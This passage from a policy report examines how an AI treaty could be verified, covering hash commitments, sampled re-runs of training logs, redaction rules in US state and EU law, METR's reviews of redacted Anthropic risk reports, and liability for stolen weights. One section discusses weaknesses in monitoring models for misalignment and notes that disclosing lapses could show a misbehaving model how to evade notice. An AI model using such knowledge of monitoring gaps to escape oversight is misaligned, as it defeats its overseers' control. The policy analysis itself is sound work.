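The centre's location would determine whether it could work under an American export ban. If it were in Switzerland, the ban would stop American developers from sending it the weights or code that it had to check. A centre in the United States would comply with the ban, but Chinese engineers would have to inspect its hardware and then make sure that nobody altered it after they left. China would probably demand a similar centre for its own developers. Each centre would then be under the physical control of the government whose firms it was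 checking. Seals, cameras and resident foreign staff would make tampering harder, though neither government could rule it out.

### Exporting only a digest or an answer

The developer could keep its files in its own country and export only a cryptographic hash of them, which is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash. The developer could send the Chinese government the hash of a two-terabyte model in one line of text. If inspectors tested the model in June, they could check in September whether the model in use still had the same hash.

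Matching hashes would show that the model had not changed, but not what it could do. Any update, harmless or forbidden, would change the hash. The treaty would also need a way to replace its hash function if someone broke it. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found make this more pressing.

Hashes are more useful if the developer hands them over while it is training a model. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a site's records by repeating some of its work in a data centre that both sides trust. In Yonadav Shavit's 2023 version, the developer regularly saves the weights during training and commits to their hashes, so that it cannot secretly rewrite the record later. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the run, and the trusted centre repeats each one from the saved weights to check that it produces the next saved copy, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. The foreign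 government needs to learn only whether the results match.

This could take little computing. The Iowa site's 20,000 chips provide 43.2 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter, and a forbidden run of 10^24 operations would use about 280,000 chip-hours. Suppose the site divides its log into 100,000 equal pieces and disguises the run as lawful work in about 650 of them. If the inspectors choose 460 pieces at random, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the false pieces. A trusted centre with 2,000 chips could repeat the work in all 460 in about four days.

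Gaps in the log are a harder problem. The forbidden run needs only 0.65 percent of the quarter's chip-hours, so the site must account for more than 99.3 percent of its capacity to rule out a hidden run. Chips are probably broken or waiting for work more than 0.7 percent of the time, so inspectors would need power readings or sealed monitoring devices to confirm that idle chips had been idle.

A yes-or-no answer can also hide how close a model came to the limit. If a treaty banned models that scored above 50 on a test of hacking ability, a model that scored 49 and one that scored 5 would both pass. The other government might prefer to see the score, but it could use a series of exact scores to work out how fast the developer was improving. A low score also does not prove that the model lacks the ability, because the science of testing models is still immature.

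### What AI laws already let firms withhold

Legislators have already had to balance some of these secrets against outside scrutiny. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish their safety rules and summaries of their risk assessments. They decide for themselves what to redact, and may remove whatever is "necessary to protect" their trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret.

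Martinez notes that this right covers only published documents. The developer must also send the state reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of the risks from models used internally, but California exempts both from its public records law. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators amended the bill to make the internal assessments secret. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

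New York's RAISE Act permits redactions on the same grounds and also requires developers to describe and justify them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its drafters clearly worked from the Californian text, because the statement of purpose in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches one in SB 53 almost word for word. Illinois copied the redaction clause itself. Within ten months of California's law, three states had adopted much the same protection for developers, which suggests that other countries could quickly copy a secrecy clause in one country's AI inspection law.

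Illinois went further than the others on access. It is the only one of the three that requires independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must give its auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. This is the closest American law comes to an on-site inspection of an AI developer, and developers would probably ask for similar restrictions in a treaty.

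The auditor's report must explain how the audit was done and what kind of information the auditor reviewed. But the developer redacts the report before sending a copy to the state, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general receive it "with redactions" even when they request it. The auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays, can therefore see more than the government can. The law bars financial ties between the two and payment that depends on the result, but these rules would reassure investors more than they would reassure a rival government. A treaty that worked the same way would let inspectors see everything but let the accused firm edit their report.

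The Californian and Illinois laws both require developers to report a "critical safety incident", but unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, counts as one only if it results in death or injury. These provisions therefore don't require a developer to tell the state about a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) already allows foreign officials to examine an American model. Under Article 92, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate serious risks across the Union. The Commission may demand access through an API, the connection that customers' software uses to send a model questions, or by other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access risks a fine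 of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 78 requires officials and experts to respect trade secrets, explicitly including source code, to request only data that is strictly necessary, and to delete it when they no longer need it. But the Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the Union that have agreed to protect it, so an American developer's secrets could reach the government of a third country. Testing through an API would greatly reduce that risk because officials would see the model's answers without holding its weights. A rival could train an imitation on enough of those answers, but inspectors would need far fewer for a test.

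### How redactions changed one reviewer's view

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what a reader of a redacted document can miss. The company published one version in August and kept a fuller one for internal use. The report covers misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and describes how Anthropic monitors its own use of its models. Automated reviews check that use afterward, and other controls block some actions immediately.

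In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed only the internal version of that section for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to its safeguards and found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

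A government that read only the public version would therefore have trusted Anthropic's monitoring too much. The company may have withheld the examples because describing a lapse in monitoring could show a thief, or a misbehaving model, how to escape notice, though this is a guess at its motive. That would be a good reason, and it applies most strongly to evidence of weak safeguards, which a foreign government would also most want to see.

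Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. A treaty could not rely on such restraint, because if firms could veto critical reports, other governments could not treat the absence of such reports as evidence of compliance.

METR obtained better terms for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could still redact the results, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, along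 with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table gave readers a rough idea of how much was missing, though they still could not check METR's reasoning.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but it didn't show readers how close the company was to two. A treaty that let inspectors take away only a yes or no answer would have the same weakness.

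Redactions do not always matter this much. METR (2025) read the redacted and unredacted versions of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from cases it noted. The study of research speed was harder to publish because the facts that answered its question were commercial secrets. Treaty inspectors would have the same trouble if they had to judge how a developer trained its models, but much less if they only had to count chips.

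### Who would pay for a stolen model?

Suppose Congress extended the compensation rules of section 103 to AI inspections. Nine months after inspectors visit the Iowa data centre, the weights of the developer's best model turn up on a server abroad, and the developer claims the theft cost it $20 billion.

The Treasury could find the money, because a permanent fund with no fixed limit pays most court judgments against the United States. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the government had to honour a promise to health insurers who claimed about $12 billion. But Congress might hesitate to promise such sums to some of the world's richest companies, especially since the promise would weaken their incentive to guard their weights. It could cap the payments, limit them to developers that met a security standard, or make the industry share the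 cost, much as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes nuclear plant operators contribute to a common pool after a serious accident.

Section 103's rules of proof would work badly for AI. The section accepts as evidence that a competitor released a matching product soon after an inspection. Such a release is suspicious in the ink trade, where processes change slowly. But AI developers catch up with one another every few months without stealing anything, so almost any inspected developer could point to a rival's new model. The government would then have to prove that the inspectors were innocent.

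The government would have a much easier defence if the inspectors had never had access to the weights. Computers can log every file that a visitor opens, and an exact copy of the weights has the same hash as the original, so the government could show that the stolen file was one the inspectors had never been able to reach. Denying inspectors access to the weights would therefore protect the Treasury as well as the developer. This defence would not work for stolen ideas, because they can't be identified by a hash.

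The largest losses from a stolen model could fall on people other than its developer. If criminals used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, section 103 would compensate the developer but not the hospital. Paying the developer also would not bring the model back under control.

Congress might therefore rely more on deterrence. Section 103's penalties for governments, which restrict arms sales, aid and loans, could hurt a small country that depends on American help. They would have little effect on China, which has received no American weapons since 1989, gets little aid and can finance itself. A government that expected a leading AI model to give it a military advantage would probably accept all of these penalties.

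Sanctions on a company that used the stolen model might work better, because the company may depend on American banks. But a company can run a stolen model in private, and investigators might never find the copy. Even with good evidence against an inspector, investigators would have to show that the inspector's government had knowingly encouraged the theft.

China could also retaliate by passing the same law and using it against American inspectors and their families. A treaty like the MIRI draft is built around these two countries, so if the United States punished an inspector's home state, it could be punishing China, whose participation the treaty needs. China would probably respond by sending the American inspectors home.
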